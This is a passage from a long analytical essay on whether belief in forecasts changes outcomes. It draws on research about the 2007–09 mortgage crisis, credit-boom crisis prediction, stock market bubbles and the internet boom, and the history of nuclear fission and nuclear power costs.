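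Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov described a related effect, the "volatility paradox", in a 2014 model of an economy with banks. When assets become less risky, banks borrow more, and the extra debt can leave the whole system at least as fragile as before. Suppose a fund wants its own capital to swing by about 20% in a typical year. If its assets swing by 10%, it can hold assets worth twice its capital, half of them bought with borrowed money. If the assets become calmer and swing by only 2%, it can hold ten times its capital. A 10% fall in asset prices would have cost the fund a fifth of its capital before, but would now cost it everything. Minsky's borrowers are too optimistic, but the banks in this model need not be mistaken about anything, so a real improvement in safety can have the same result as an imagined one. The model also implies that inventions for sharing risk, such as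 pooled loans, can make crises more frequent.

Both theories depend on lenders allowing more debt when they see less danger. Lenders do this in many models of speculation, according to Simsek's (2021) review, *The Macroeconomics of Financial Speculation*, in which the limit on borrowing depends on how bad lenders think the worst outcomes could be.

Once prices fall, debt spreads the losses. Much of the financial industry funded its securities with very short-term loans. Kliesen recounts that in 2007–09 some lenders refused to renew these loans, while others lent less against the same securities. The gap between a security's value and the loan against it is called the "haircut". With a haircut of 2%, a firm with $2 of its own money can hold $100 of mortgage securities. If the haircut rises to 10%, the same $2 supports only $20 of securities, and the firm has to sell the other $80 or raise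 $8 more in capital. When many firms sell at once, prices fall further and lenders raise the haircut again.

The commenter who answered Yudkowsky argued instead that b is zero and that the chance of the slump was always 10%, which the models missed. If defaults really had been independent, the commenter said, cheap mortgages would not have made them dependent. Another commenter replied that the people and companies that lose money on mortgage securities have mortgages themselves and employ others who do. Once so many people have a stake in the same securities, one bad bet can set off a chain of defaults that would not have happened before the securities existed.

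Some evidence suggests that the people selling the securities believed in them. Baron and Xiong cite a study by Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, who found that leading investment banks knew house prices could crash but thought it very unlikely. Baron and Xiong also cite a study which found that employees in the mortgage-securities business bought second homes more eagerly than comparison groups during the boom, and lost more as a result. These purchases suggest that the employees did not privately expect a crash.

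Evidence on the supply of credit supports the next link, from belief to lending. Kliesen describes work by Atif Mian and Amir Sufi on two explanations of the 2000s boom. Either households wanted to borrow more because a more productive economy had raised their prospects, or lenders offered more because of financial inventions such as pooling. Mian and Sufi's data favoured the second explanation. This doesn't settle whether the extra lending made defaults more correlated, because a slump that had always been possible would have looked much the same.

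Both views are probably partly right, though the models' error may have mattered more. Suppose bankers put the chance of a slump at 1%. The true chance would have been 10% if lenders had stayed cautious, but belief in the low estimate made them careless, which raised it to 15%. That belief accounts for 5 of the 14 percentage points by which the bankers were wrong. The other 9 are ordinary error, like that of an engineer who tests a bridge only in good weather.

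### Had traders priced the danger in?

If arbitrage caused these failures, there should be signs that people traded on the danger. Traders who saw a dangerous boom would sell bank shares and mortgage securities, prices would fall early, and lenders would find it harder to raise money for more loans. Many officials regarded crises as unforeseeable. Greenwood and colleagues quote Hank Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who led the US response in 2008, as saying that nobody can reliably predict crises.

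Greenwood and colleagues studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and defined a "red zone" of rapid growth in both debt and asset prices over the previous three years. A country is in the business red zone if its companies' debt has grown by more than about 9% of national output and share prices have risen by more than about 30% after inflation. It is in the household red zone if household debt has grown by more than about 7.6% of output and house prices have risen by more than about 13.5% after inflation. The table gives the percentage of country-years followed by the start of a financial crisis. The "ordinary" columns cover country-years in which debt growth and price growth were both near the middle of the range.

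| Crisis begins within | Business, ordinary | Business, red zone | Household, ordinary | Household, red zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 14.0% |
| 2 years | 6.8% | 26.7% | 3.3% | 26.3% |
| 3 years | 8.0% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 36.8% |
| 4 years | 10.2% | 48.0% | 6.7% | 41.2% |

Greenwood and colleagues put the chance of a crisis within three years at about 40% in the red zone, against about 7% in normal times. Debt and prices matter most in combination. When share prices boomed but company debt grew only at an average rate, a crisis followed within three years 11% of the time. Of the crises in the sample, 64% followed a household or company red zone within three years. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006.

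The percentages are based on fewer separate events than they seem to be. The business red zone contains about 75 country-years, and a crisis followed about 34 of them within three years, but a single crisis can account for several of those 34. Sweden was in the business red zone in 1987, 1988, 1989 and 1998, and crises began there in 1991 and 2008. The 1991 crisis makes both 1988 and 1989 count as correct warnings, while 1987 and 1998 count as false alarms.

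A more serious worry is hindsight, since it is easy to find a rule that fits past crises. Greenwood and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with data ending in 2000, before the mortgage boom. The business result hardly changed and the household result became stronger. When they set each year's thresholds using only earlier data, the red zone still raised the chance of a crisis within three years by 34 percentage points for business and 24 for households, compared with 38 and 30 in the main analysis.

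A price can allow fully for a predictable event, as with the contract on the biased coin, so predictability alone does not show that traders had failed to price the danger in. The evidence has to come from what investors earned. Suppose a bank's share has an 80% chance of being worth $120 in a year and a 20% chance of being worth $40 because of a crisis. On average, it will be worth $104. A buyer who knows about the risk of a crisis and wants to earn 4% will pay $100. A buyer who wants the same return but ignores the risk will pay about $115 and lose around 10% on average. So if shareholders understand the danger, they should earn at least an ordinary return after a lending boom, averaged over the booms that end badly and the ones that don't.

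Baron and Xiong ran this test on 20 developed countries from 1920 to 2012. When bank lending had grown faster than in 95% of earlier observations, the average return on bank shares over the next three years was 37.3 percentage points below the return on safe investments. Crashes were more likely after such booms, but shareholders did not earn a higher return for bearing that risk. The pattern also appears between 1950 and 2003, which excludes the Great Depression and the mortgage crisis. An unusual appetite for risk could explain why investors accept a low return, but it is hard to see why they would hold the shares if they expected a loss that large. Baron and Xiong conclude that shareholders were too optimistic or overlooked the chance of a crash.

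A 2025 study from Harvard and Copenhagen Business School found a similar pattern among market experts, concluding that "the most bullish forecasts predict the highest crash risk", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *These prophets of economic doom are worried about another collapse*. The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment website, gives figures for individual shares that boomed and then crashed. At the peak, analysts on average forecast a return of 52% over the next year, compared with 35% for the market as a whole, and only 7% of forecasts were for a loss. These figures overstate how badly analysts judged these booms, because the researchers could identify a peak only after the crash, which guarantees that the optimists at the peak were wrong, and because analysts who expect 35% from the market are clearly optimistic at all times. The link between the most bullish forecasts and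 later crashes is better evidence, because an investor could have used it in advance.

Some professionals see the danger. Thesmar and Verner (2026), in *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, studied a set of forecasts that became gloomier after share prices had risen and that predicted later returns. Individual investors and most professional forecasters did worse. But betting against a boom is expensive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the economist Dean Baker sold his flat in Washington in 2004 because he expected house prices to fall, but they kept rising for about two years. Shleifer and Vishny's argument implies that a fund that had bet borrowed money on the same view might have lost its clients before prices turned. Simsek adds that restrictions on short selling keep pessimists out of the market, so optimists set the price.

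The warning about lending booms can be compared with stock-trading patterns, which lost roughly half their returns after journals published them. By 1978, Minsky and the historian Charles Kindleberger had set out the theory that these booms lead to crises. In 2002, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe published evidence from 34 countries that fast growth in lending and asset prices predicts banking crises. Five years later, the same combination preceded the largest crisis since the 1930s. The household signal has weakened somewhat over the past two decades but is still strong, and the business signal has held up. The warning could stop predicting crises if regulators acted on it and restricted lending in time, but too few did so before 2008.

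The reply's second step therefore fails for this part of the record. Traders remove a pattern in share prices by acting on it, but that is not how the claim that mortgages were safe was defeated. Too many traders believed the claim, and those who did not lacked the means to correct the price. Belief in it may have made the crisis worse by encouraging risky loans, but that kind of carelessness also occurs outside markets, as does overconfidence after a short run of good years.

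### Claims of safety and claims of danger

The failed claims were that an old danger had gone. People said that governments had learned to manage their debts, or that pooled mortgages would not default together, and in both cases the danger came back. Base rates are directly relevant to such claims. If a banking crisis begins in a typical country in 4% of years, the chance of at least one in 25 years is 1 − 0.96^25, or 64%, so anyone who promises a generation without a crisis needs a very good reason.

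The same history is much less useful against someone who warns of a danger. Those who warned about mortgages in 2005 relied on past experience, while those who dismissed them thought something new had made it irrelevant. A list of financial crises can't give the probability of a danger that has never occurred, and it is little help in predicting whether a new machine will work. Reinhart and Rogoff's record mostly tests claims that something new is safe, rather than claims that it is dangerous or can do something new.

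A list of crises is also an unfair test of claims of a new era, because it leaves out the claims that proved right. Suppose 100 governments announce that they have reformed and will never default again, and 30 of them default. A historian of defaults will study those 30 and find that each made a mistaken claim. The other 70 never appear in the list, so a reader could easily conclude that such claims always fail.

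A French minister who said in 1820 that this time was different would have been right, despite the country's record. France had defaulted on its foreign debts ten times between 1558 and 1812, about once every 28 years. At that rate, it would have defaulted about seven more times by 2006, but Reinhart and Rogoff list no defaults in that period, apart from a dispute over whether France failed to repay part of its First World War debts to the United States. Deposit insurance is a more limited success. It has effectively ended runs by depositors on ordinary American banks, as Kliesen notes, although similar runs broke out in 2007–09 among firms that it did not cover.

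To find out how often such claims fail, someone would have to collect them as they were made and follow up every one. Greenwood and colleagues come closer to this than a list of crises does, because they count every red zone, including those that were not followed by a crisis. No crisis began within three years in 55% of the business red zones and 63% of the household ones. But their data cover debts and prices, and do not show in how many of those booms anyone claimed that the old rules no longer applied.

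## Internet shares in the 1990s and the record of stock market booms

In the internet boom of the late 1990s, many people said that the old rules no longer applied. They claimed that the internet would change how people communicate and do business, and that internet shares were worth their price. These two claims were easy to confuse. The internet did change business, but most people who bought the shares near the top lost most of their money. Both sides in an argument about new eras can therefore cite the boom.

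### Forecasts of use and forecasts of price

In May 1995, Bill Gates told Microsoft's executives in a memo that the internet was the most important development since the IBM PC of 1981. Not every expert was so hopeful. That December, Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for linking computers, predicted in a magazine column that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996. (In 1997, Metcalfe put the column in a blender and swallowed it in front of an audience.)

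The number of internet users grew from 16 million in 1995 to 300 million in 2000, according to *Boom*, a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber quoted in Arena Magazine's *Bubbling Up*. The number kept growing through the crash. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about 1 billion people were online in 2005 and 5.5 billion in 2024. Shopping moved online more slowly. Online sales made up about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 and about 16% in 2024, according to the US Census Bureau.

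Some claims about the growth of internet use were far too high. In April 1998, the US Commerce Department repeated an estimate by UUNET, a network operator, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold in three years. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year, or growing eightfold in three years. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Odlyzko (2010), in a paper also called *This time is different*, estimates that about $100 billion was wasted on long-distance fibre in the United States. People who expected the internet to spread were right, but some of them lost fortunes because they overestimated how fast it would grow.

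Forecasts of share prices did worse, although some came true for a while. In December 1998, the analyst Henry Blodget forecast that Amazon's shares, then at about $240, would reach $400 within a year. Investors rushed to buy, and the price passed $400 within a month. By the autumn of 2001, the shares had lost more than 90% of their peak value. In 1999, James Glassman and Kevin Hassett argued in *Dow 36,000* that shares were hardly riskier than bonds and that the Dow Jones index should more than triple within about five years, but the index did not reach 36,000 until 2021.

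The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002, according to *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009). The episode was a bubble in the sense used here, a large rise in prices followed by a fall that reverses the whole gain. The index lost three quarters of its peak value and did not pass that peak until 2015. Yet American productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in the 1990s to a three-year average of 2.5% by 2004.

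### Who keeps the gains

Suppose a new technology will bring benefits worth $1 trillion in today's money. Investors expect the companies that sell it to keep 20% of this as profit, so they pay $200 billion for the shares. The technology delivers the full $1 trillion, but rivals copy it and cut prices until the companies keep only 4%, and the other $960 billion goes to customers. The shares are now worth $40 billion, so the investors have lost 80% of their money. Had the benefits been twice as large as forecast, the shares would still have been worth only $80 billion.

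A share of 4% is higher than the historical average. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that, since the Second World War, innovators in American business outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations. They keep about 7% at first, and the share shrinks as others catch up.

Nordhaus also worked out what investors in the late 1990s would have had to believe. Suppose the internet and related industries made up 5% of the economy, and their productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If the companies kept 90% of the resulting gains, their value would rise by about $6 trillion, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2% and the rise in value shrank in proportion, it would be only about $150 billion. The prices could therefore be far too high even if investors were right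 about the jump in productivity growth. The 2.2% is an average over very different industries, and a few internet companies with little competition have clearly kept much more, but a buyer of the whole sector in 2000 needed almost every company to do so.

Cars had a similar history. *Is It a Bubble?* (Marks, 2025), a memo prompted by the price of AI shares, quotes the investor Warren Buffett as saying in 1999 that anyone who had foreseen what cars would do to America would have wanted to invest in them, but that only three of some 2,000 car companies survived. That count somewhat exaggerates investors' losses, since a company that disappeared in a merger may have paid its shareholders well. Investors' returns also depended on when they bought. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) reports that American car shares at least doubled in the two years to March 1928. They rose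 another 30% over the next eleven months and then fell by about half.

Investors can also profit from a boom, as those who funded British railways in the mid-1830s did. They committed more than 8% of a year's national output to new lines and eventually spent about twice that. Prices soon fell, and for years shares in many lines traded below what their holders had paid in. But by July 1847, Odlyzko reports, established railways were paying dividends of 7.3% on the money invested, when investors would accept as little as about 4% on fairly risky shares. Odlyzko thinks this success did much to cause the larger mania of the 1840s, in which investors did badly. By 1855, *The Economist* considered the railways an honour to the country as engineering but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

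The second railway mania also shows how belief can affect the two claims in opposite directions. If investors believe that railways will be profitable, they build more of them, which makes the forecast that trains will cover the country more likely to come true. But the new lines compete for passengers with one another and with the old ones, which makes high profits less likely. In the linear model, the response b is positive for miles of track and negative for profit per mile. A critic who looks only at shareholders' returns will conclude that both forecasts failed.

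### A rational explanation

Factors other than competition might also make shares fall while a technology succeeds. Pástor and Veronesi built a model in which share prices rise and fall as they did in the internet boom, even though no investor makes a mistake.

At first, only a few companies use the new technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. If it disappoints, only those companies' shareholders lose, and they can limit that risk by also holding other shares. As the companies report good results, investors expect higher profits and the companies' share prices rise. Eventually the technology looks good enough for the whole economy to adopt. From then on, a disappointment would make almost everybody poorer, and holding other shares no longer protects against it. Investors demand a higher return for this risk, so they pay less for the same expected profits.

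Suppose investors expect a share to make a single payment of $100 in ten years, and they require a return of 5% a year. They will pay 100/1.05^10, or $61. Good news then doubles the expected payment to $200, and the price rises to $123. When the risk spreads to the whole economy, investors require 12% instead of 5%. The price falls to 200/1.12^10, or $64, and its chart would look like a bubble, even though investors still expect to receive $200.

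In the model, no investor could have predicted the fall, because nobody knew beforehand that the technology would spread so widely. Historians study the technologies that did spread, whose risk eventually affected everybody. Investors earn a fair return on average across all new technologies, including forgotten ones.

Pástor and Veronesi find some of the signs that the model predicts. Between 1997 and mid-2002, the Nasdaq's beta, which is how far it typically moves when the whole market moves by 1%, rose from 1 to 2. The American railway network more than tripled in length over the 1850s, and railway shares fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 34%. But excited investors who later panicked could also raise the Nasdaq's beta, and a higher required return doesn't explain why telecoms companies laid so much unneeded cable. The model probably explains part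 of the fall, with the rest due to investors who had expected too much.

It is hard to say how large each part was. Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* gives the example of the Radio Corporation of America, whose shares cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at their peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. These prices alone are not enough to tell whether the buyers of 1929 were foolish or made a reasonable bet that went wrong. Goldfarb and Kirsch use the word "bubble" only where there is further evidence of foolishness, such as a rush of inexperienced buyers.

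### How often booms reverse

Famous bubbles are a biased sample of booms because they are remembered for their crashes. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, avoided this bias by counting every large rise. Their monthly index covered 100 large American companies and excluded dividends. For each rise, they checked whether prices rose again by the same percentage within five years, and whether they fell far enough to wipe out the original gain.

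| Rise in prices | Episodes | Another such rise within 5 years | Full reversal within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in three years | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% in three years | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% in three years | 65 | 7 | 10 |
| 25% in one year | 315 | 161 | 37 |
| 50% in one year | 43 | 18 | 8 |

After a rise of 50% in three years, another such rise followed 37% of the time and a full reversal 13% of the time. In at least half of the episodes, neither happened. Within one year, however, full reversals outnumbered further rises by 23 to 14. Goetzmann and colleagues write that further booms were more common than reversals at every threshold for three-year rises, but they count 7 further booms and 10 reversals after doublings.

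As with the red zones for debt, these counts rest on far fewer separate events than they seem to, because the episodes overlap. Suppose the index jumps from 100 to 160 in a single month and stays there for four years. A researcher who compares each month's price with the price three years earlier will find a 60% gain in the month of the jump and in each of the next 35 months, so one jump produces 36 episodes. If the index then drops back to 100, this single bubble counts as 36 full reversals.

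If the 65 doublings were independent, 10 reversals would imply a reversal rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 24%. If they instead came from three separate booms, one of which reversed, the interval would run from about 1% to 91%, too wide to be of much use to an investor. Goetzmann and colleagues acknowledge that the 7 further doublings and 10 reversals may reflect only one or two events.

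The United States is also an unusually successful country, so its record may be too encouraging. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann 2015), an earlier study of stock markets around the world since 1900, estimated that a market that had doubled had about a 10% chance of going on to lose those gains. Crashes were only slightly more likely after a boom than at other times.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You seem to contradict this. They looked at individual American industries between 1928 and 2012 and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% over two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if the shares fell by 40% or more from any point in the next two years, and 21 of the 40 cases ended in one. The chance of a crash was 20% after a run-up of 50%, 53% after one of 100% and 80% after one of 150%, compared with 14% in a typical two-year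 period. About half of 107 similar run-ups in other countries also ended in a crash.

The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams count different things. For example, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch, a share in the American Bell Telephone Company cost $145 in October 1881, $296 in March 1883 and $150 in the summer of 1884. The 49% fall exceeds the 40% that Greenwood, Shleifer and You require for a crash, but it isn't a full reversal, because the share still cost $5 more than at the start. The price then recovered to between $200 and $230. A single industry is also more volatile than the whole market, since a bad year for one industry may be a good year for another.

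Average returns can be ordinary even when crashes are frequent. In the two years after the run-up, the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average, while the other 19 gained 46%. The average return across all 40 was about zero, close to the market's return over the same periods. An investor who bet against all of them would have gained little on average and taken large risks. Even in the industries that crashed, prices first rose another 30% on average.

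The two teams disagree on one substantive point, whether a boom makes another boom more likely. Goetzmann and colleagues find that after an industry's shares double in a year, both a crash and another boom become more likely than usual, because booming industries are volatile. Greenwood, Shleifer and You find no increase in further booms. In their data, a gain of at least 40% above the return on safe investments followed 20% of run-ups of 50% but only 13% of run-ups of 150%. However, the teams define booms differently, and the 13% is only two of 15 cases. The industry episodes are also clustered, with eight of the 21 crashes belonging to the booms of the late 1920s and the late 1990s.

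A crash after a run-up was also more likely when prices had accelerated, when young companies' shares had risen more than old ones', and when many companies were issuing new shares. In March 1999, 48% of software companies had issued a substantial number of new shares or joined the stock market within the past year. Sales growth did not help to predict which American industries would crash, though it helped somewhat in other countries. A crash is therefore weak evidence about whether the companies' products were selling.

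A reasonable base rate is therefore about one reversal in ten for a whole stock market that has doubled, and about one crash in two for an industry that has doubled while far outpacing the market. Both figures are rough, and they describe share prices, not how much people use a technology. Software use kept growing after the 1992 run-up in software shares, which did not end in a crash, and after the 1999 run-up, which did.

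### Bubbles that leave something behind

A bubble can do some good even when its investors lose money, if it pays for useful things that would otherwise have come much later or not at all. The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that this had happened repeatedly, from the Industrial Revolution to the car. In her account, speculators pay for more equipment than the market can yet use, most of them lose their money, and later companies get the equipment cheaply. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* applies this argument to the fibre that Odlyzko counts as waste. The companies that laid the fibre went bankrupt, so later users did not have to pay back the cost of building it, and much of today's internet traffic came to depend on it.

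Hobart and Huber distinguish mean-reversion bubbles from inflection bubbles. In a mean-reversion bubble, such as the American mortgage boom, investors borrow heavily because they expect present trends to continue. Because of that debt, the bubble tends to end in forced selling, as in 2007–09. In an inflection bubble, investors mostly buy shares, because they expect the future to be very different from the past. They can lose everything, but they usually have no lender demanding repayment, and the technology may survive their losses. The difference in cost can be large. Quinn and Turner (2020), in *The Bubble Triangle*, cite estimates that banking crises since 1970 have cost between 15% and 25% of a year's national output, and add that not all bubbles are so destructive.

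According to Hobart and Huber, inflection bubbles are useful because they coordinate investment. In the 1990s, an online shop needed customers who were already online, but people had little reason to go online until there were shops and other sites to visit. Suppose a company would earn $10 million from an online shop if enough others built the rest of the network, and lose $5 million if they did not. The shop is worth building only if the chance that the others will build is above one in three. If a forecast convinces everyone that the chance is one in two, the whole network can get built, even if each would otherwise have waited. The New Atlantis' *Are We Under-Bubbled?* reports that Hobart and Huber consider this kind of self-fulfilling belief central to how a bubble works.

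Bayesian Investor's *Boom* (2024), a review of the book, calls the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", but partly because Hobart and Huber redefine "bubble" in ways that support it. The complaint is fair, because their examples include the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which had no share price that could collapse. Marks finds the distinction useful but objects that inflection bubbles also destroy investors' wealth, even as they speed up progress.

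The distinction is also difficult to apply during a boom. Investors can find out how much companies have borrowed, but they cannot yet know whether the technology will last. The internet boom does not fit neatly into either category. Online shops and other websites raised money mainly by selling shares, and left little equipment behind. The telecoms companies had debts they could not repay, as in a mean-reversion bubble, but their fibre lasted.

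The boom produced software as well as fibre. Stratechery gives the example of a feature that let a web page update without reloading, which Microsoft added to its browser in 1999 while trying to beat Netscape. Programmers later used it to run office software inside the browser. Investors' belief in the internet clearly helped to pay for such things, so b was above zero for the speed at which the network grew. But 16 million people were already using the internet in 1995, before most of the boom's money arrived. Without the boom, the network would probably have grown more slowly, but it is hard to believe that it would have stopped at a small fraction of its present size.

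## Three claims about nuclear energy

During the internet boom, investors' optimism affected how fast companies extended a network that already worked. Nuclear energy is a harder test, because people made large claims about it before anyone knew whether they were true. They said that neutrons could set off a chain reaction, that nuclear power stations would make electricity almost free, and that atomic nuclei could fuse in a jar at room temperature. The chain reaction worked, electricity never became almost free, and the fusion probably never happened. All three claims concern physical technology, where the reply's third step says belief has no effect.

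### Moonshine

Physicists have known since about 1903 that atoms contain an enormous amount of energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collected nearly four decades of forecasts about releasing it. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky called its release inevitable, though perhaps a century away. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to travel to the Moon before anyone released it. The American physicist Robert Millikan thought the creator had made the world foolproof against that sort of accident.

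The most famous dismissal came from Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, at a scientific meeting in September 1933. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*, he called hopes of power from the atom "the merest moonshine". Badash and colleagues quote a more careful version, in which he ruled out such power only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

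He had a good reason. Physicists at the time split nuclei by firing protons at them. A lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts (MeV) when a proton splits it, but only about one proton in 100 million succeeded. If each proton carried 1 MeV, the experimenter used about 100 million MeV to release 17. Rutherford gave these odds in a 1936 lecture, and added that slow neutrons might do better if somebody could produce them with little energy. Niels Bohr was more pessimistic that year, and said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

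Rutherford's remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Berlin to London. Szilard realised that a nuclear reaction could sustain itself if some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. From 1934 he filed patents on the idea, and he assigned the main one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work. Beryllium, an early favourite, did not work. By the end of 1938 he had given up on indium too, and he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

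That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 MeV, whereas a chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per atom. Szilard cabled London to disregard his letter.

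The forecasts had contributed almost nothing to this discovery. Hahn and Strassmann were trying to identify some puzzling radioactive substances and were not looking for a power source. Other physicists could check the result quickly, and by early February 1939 laboratories in Copenhagen, Paris and several American cities had detected the fission fragments. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer gave a supposed proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the fragments' pulses on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about bombs.

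### Counting neutrons

For a chain reaction, each fission has to cause at least one more. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. After n generations, the number of neutrons is

N(n) = N(0) × kⁿ

A uranium fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. Some escape, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. If exactly 40% cause another fission, k is 2.5 × 0.4, or 1. If 40.024% do, k is 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubles every 1,156 generations. If 39.976% do, k is 0.9994, and the number halves at about the same rate. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, after 11,560 generations there would be about a million if k is 1.0006 and about one if k is 0.9994.

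The formula does not include what people believe. In a pile of uranium with k = 0.9994, the chain reaction dies out even if everyone in the building is sure that the pile will work.

In 1941, nobody knew whether k could exceed 1, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). Enrico Fermi led the attempt to find out. His team spaced lumps of uranium through a stack of graphite, which slows neutrons, making them far more likely to split the rare isotope uranium-235. They built thirty test piles too small to sustain a reaction and used measurements from them to design one that should be large enough.

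The U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* explains how the pile's builders knew when to stop. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. The square of the pile's effective radius, divided by this activity, falls to zero as k approaches 1. They plotted this ratio against the number of layers and extended the line to zero to predict the layer at which the pile would sustain a chain reaction. It did so at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required.

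On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, one of Fermi's colleagues pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, as Fermi had predicted, until mid-afternoon, when it kept rising. The reactor ran for 28 minutes and produced about half a watt. With every absorber removed, k was about 1.0006.

Belief did affect which pile Fermi could test. Impurities absorb neutrons, so he needed purer graphite and uranium than manufacturers had been making, and someone had to believe in the project enough to pay for them. Once the pile was built, its materials and shape determined k.

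### Secrecy and graphite

Szilard had worried about the consequences from the start. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard tried again in early 1939 by asking Fermi to keep work on fission quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It), he meant that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

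By April, Szilard and his friends had persuaded several American and British physicists to delay publication, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. On 22 April, *Nature* printed the team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within days, scientists in Germany and Britain had alerted their governments, and both began official research on uranium.

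Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the same quantity incorrectly and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was very hard to obtain. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, counts about 90 experimental piles in six countries by the end of 1946. About 20 were German, and none of those sustained a reaction.

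Weart suggests that publishing the carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war, but German officials' expectations also held the programme back. In December 1941, with the German army in trouble outside Moscow, the physicist who oversaw its uranium research wrote that the work was justified only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future". The army then cut funding for the research, which delayed any application further.

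The United States, by contrast, spent $2 billion on the bomb, and was already negotiating to build full-scale reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, before the Chicago pile had run. Bohr had dismissed the idea of a bomb in 1939 because making one would take the entire efforts of a country, which was a forecast about what a government would be willing to do.

In the linear model, the response b was therefore far from zero for the date of the first reactor and zero for whether a reactor was possible. Bothe's error delayed the Germans but did not change how many neutrons graphite absorbs.

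### "Too cheap to meter"

In August 1954, President Eisenhower signed a law that created a private nuclear power industry, according to *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985). A few weeks later Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter".

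Strauss did not name the source of this energy. His defenders have argued that he meant fusion, which joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, and which the Commission was secretly researching. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds no support for this in Strauss's papers, and the speech dealt with fission. When radio interviewers asked a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), Strauss repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it. A year later he called fusion power a very long-range prospect. Wellock concludes that Strauss meant fission but was speaking only for himself. The electricity companies were annoyed, and the president of one called the phrase "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill.

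The physics behind Strauss's optimism was sound. Splitting all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 23 million kilowatt-hours of heat, which a power station can turn into a year's electricity for roughly 700 American homes. But building the station takes borrowed money, and the interest rate affects the cost of the electricity more than the uranium does. For example, if a station costs $5,000 per kilowatt of capacity and runs 90% of the time, each kilowatt supplies 7,884 kilowatt-hours a year. Repaying the $5,000 over 40 years at 8% interest costs $419 a year, or 5.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, before the owner has bought any fuel. At 4% interest, it costs 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

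Construction costs were also far higher than forecast. According to Congressional Budget Office figures, 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the original estimate, even without interest.

Tighter regulation is the usual explanation. Safety rules multiplied during the 1970s, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators ordered changes to plants that were already under construction. Rebuilding finished work is expensive, and the delay adds interest. If a builder borrows at 8% and spends the money evenly, interest adds 22% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 51% to the cost of one that takes ten.

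The accident cannot be the main cause, because costs were already climbing. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found that, after inflation, the cost per kilowatt of new American reactors rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, while the cost for coal plants rose by 68%. He blamed earlier rules for much of the increase. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Some of the extra supervision was probably there to satisfy inspectors, so this explanation overlaps with Komanoff's. They also found that the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

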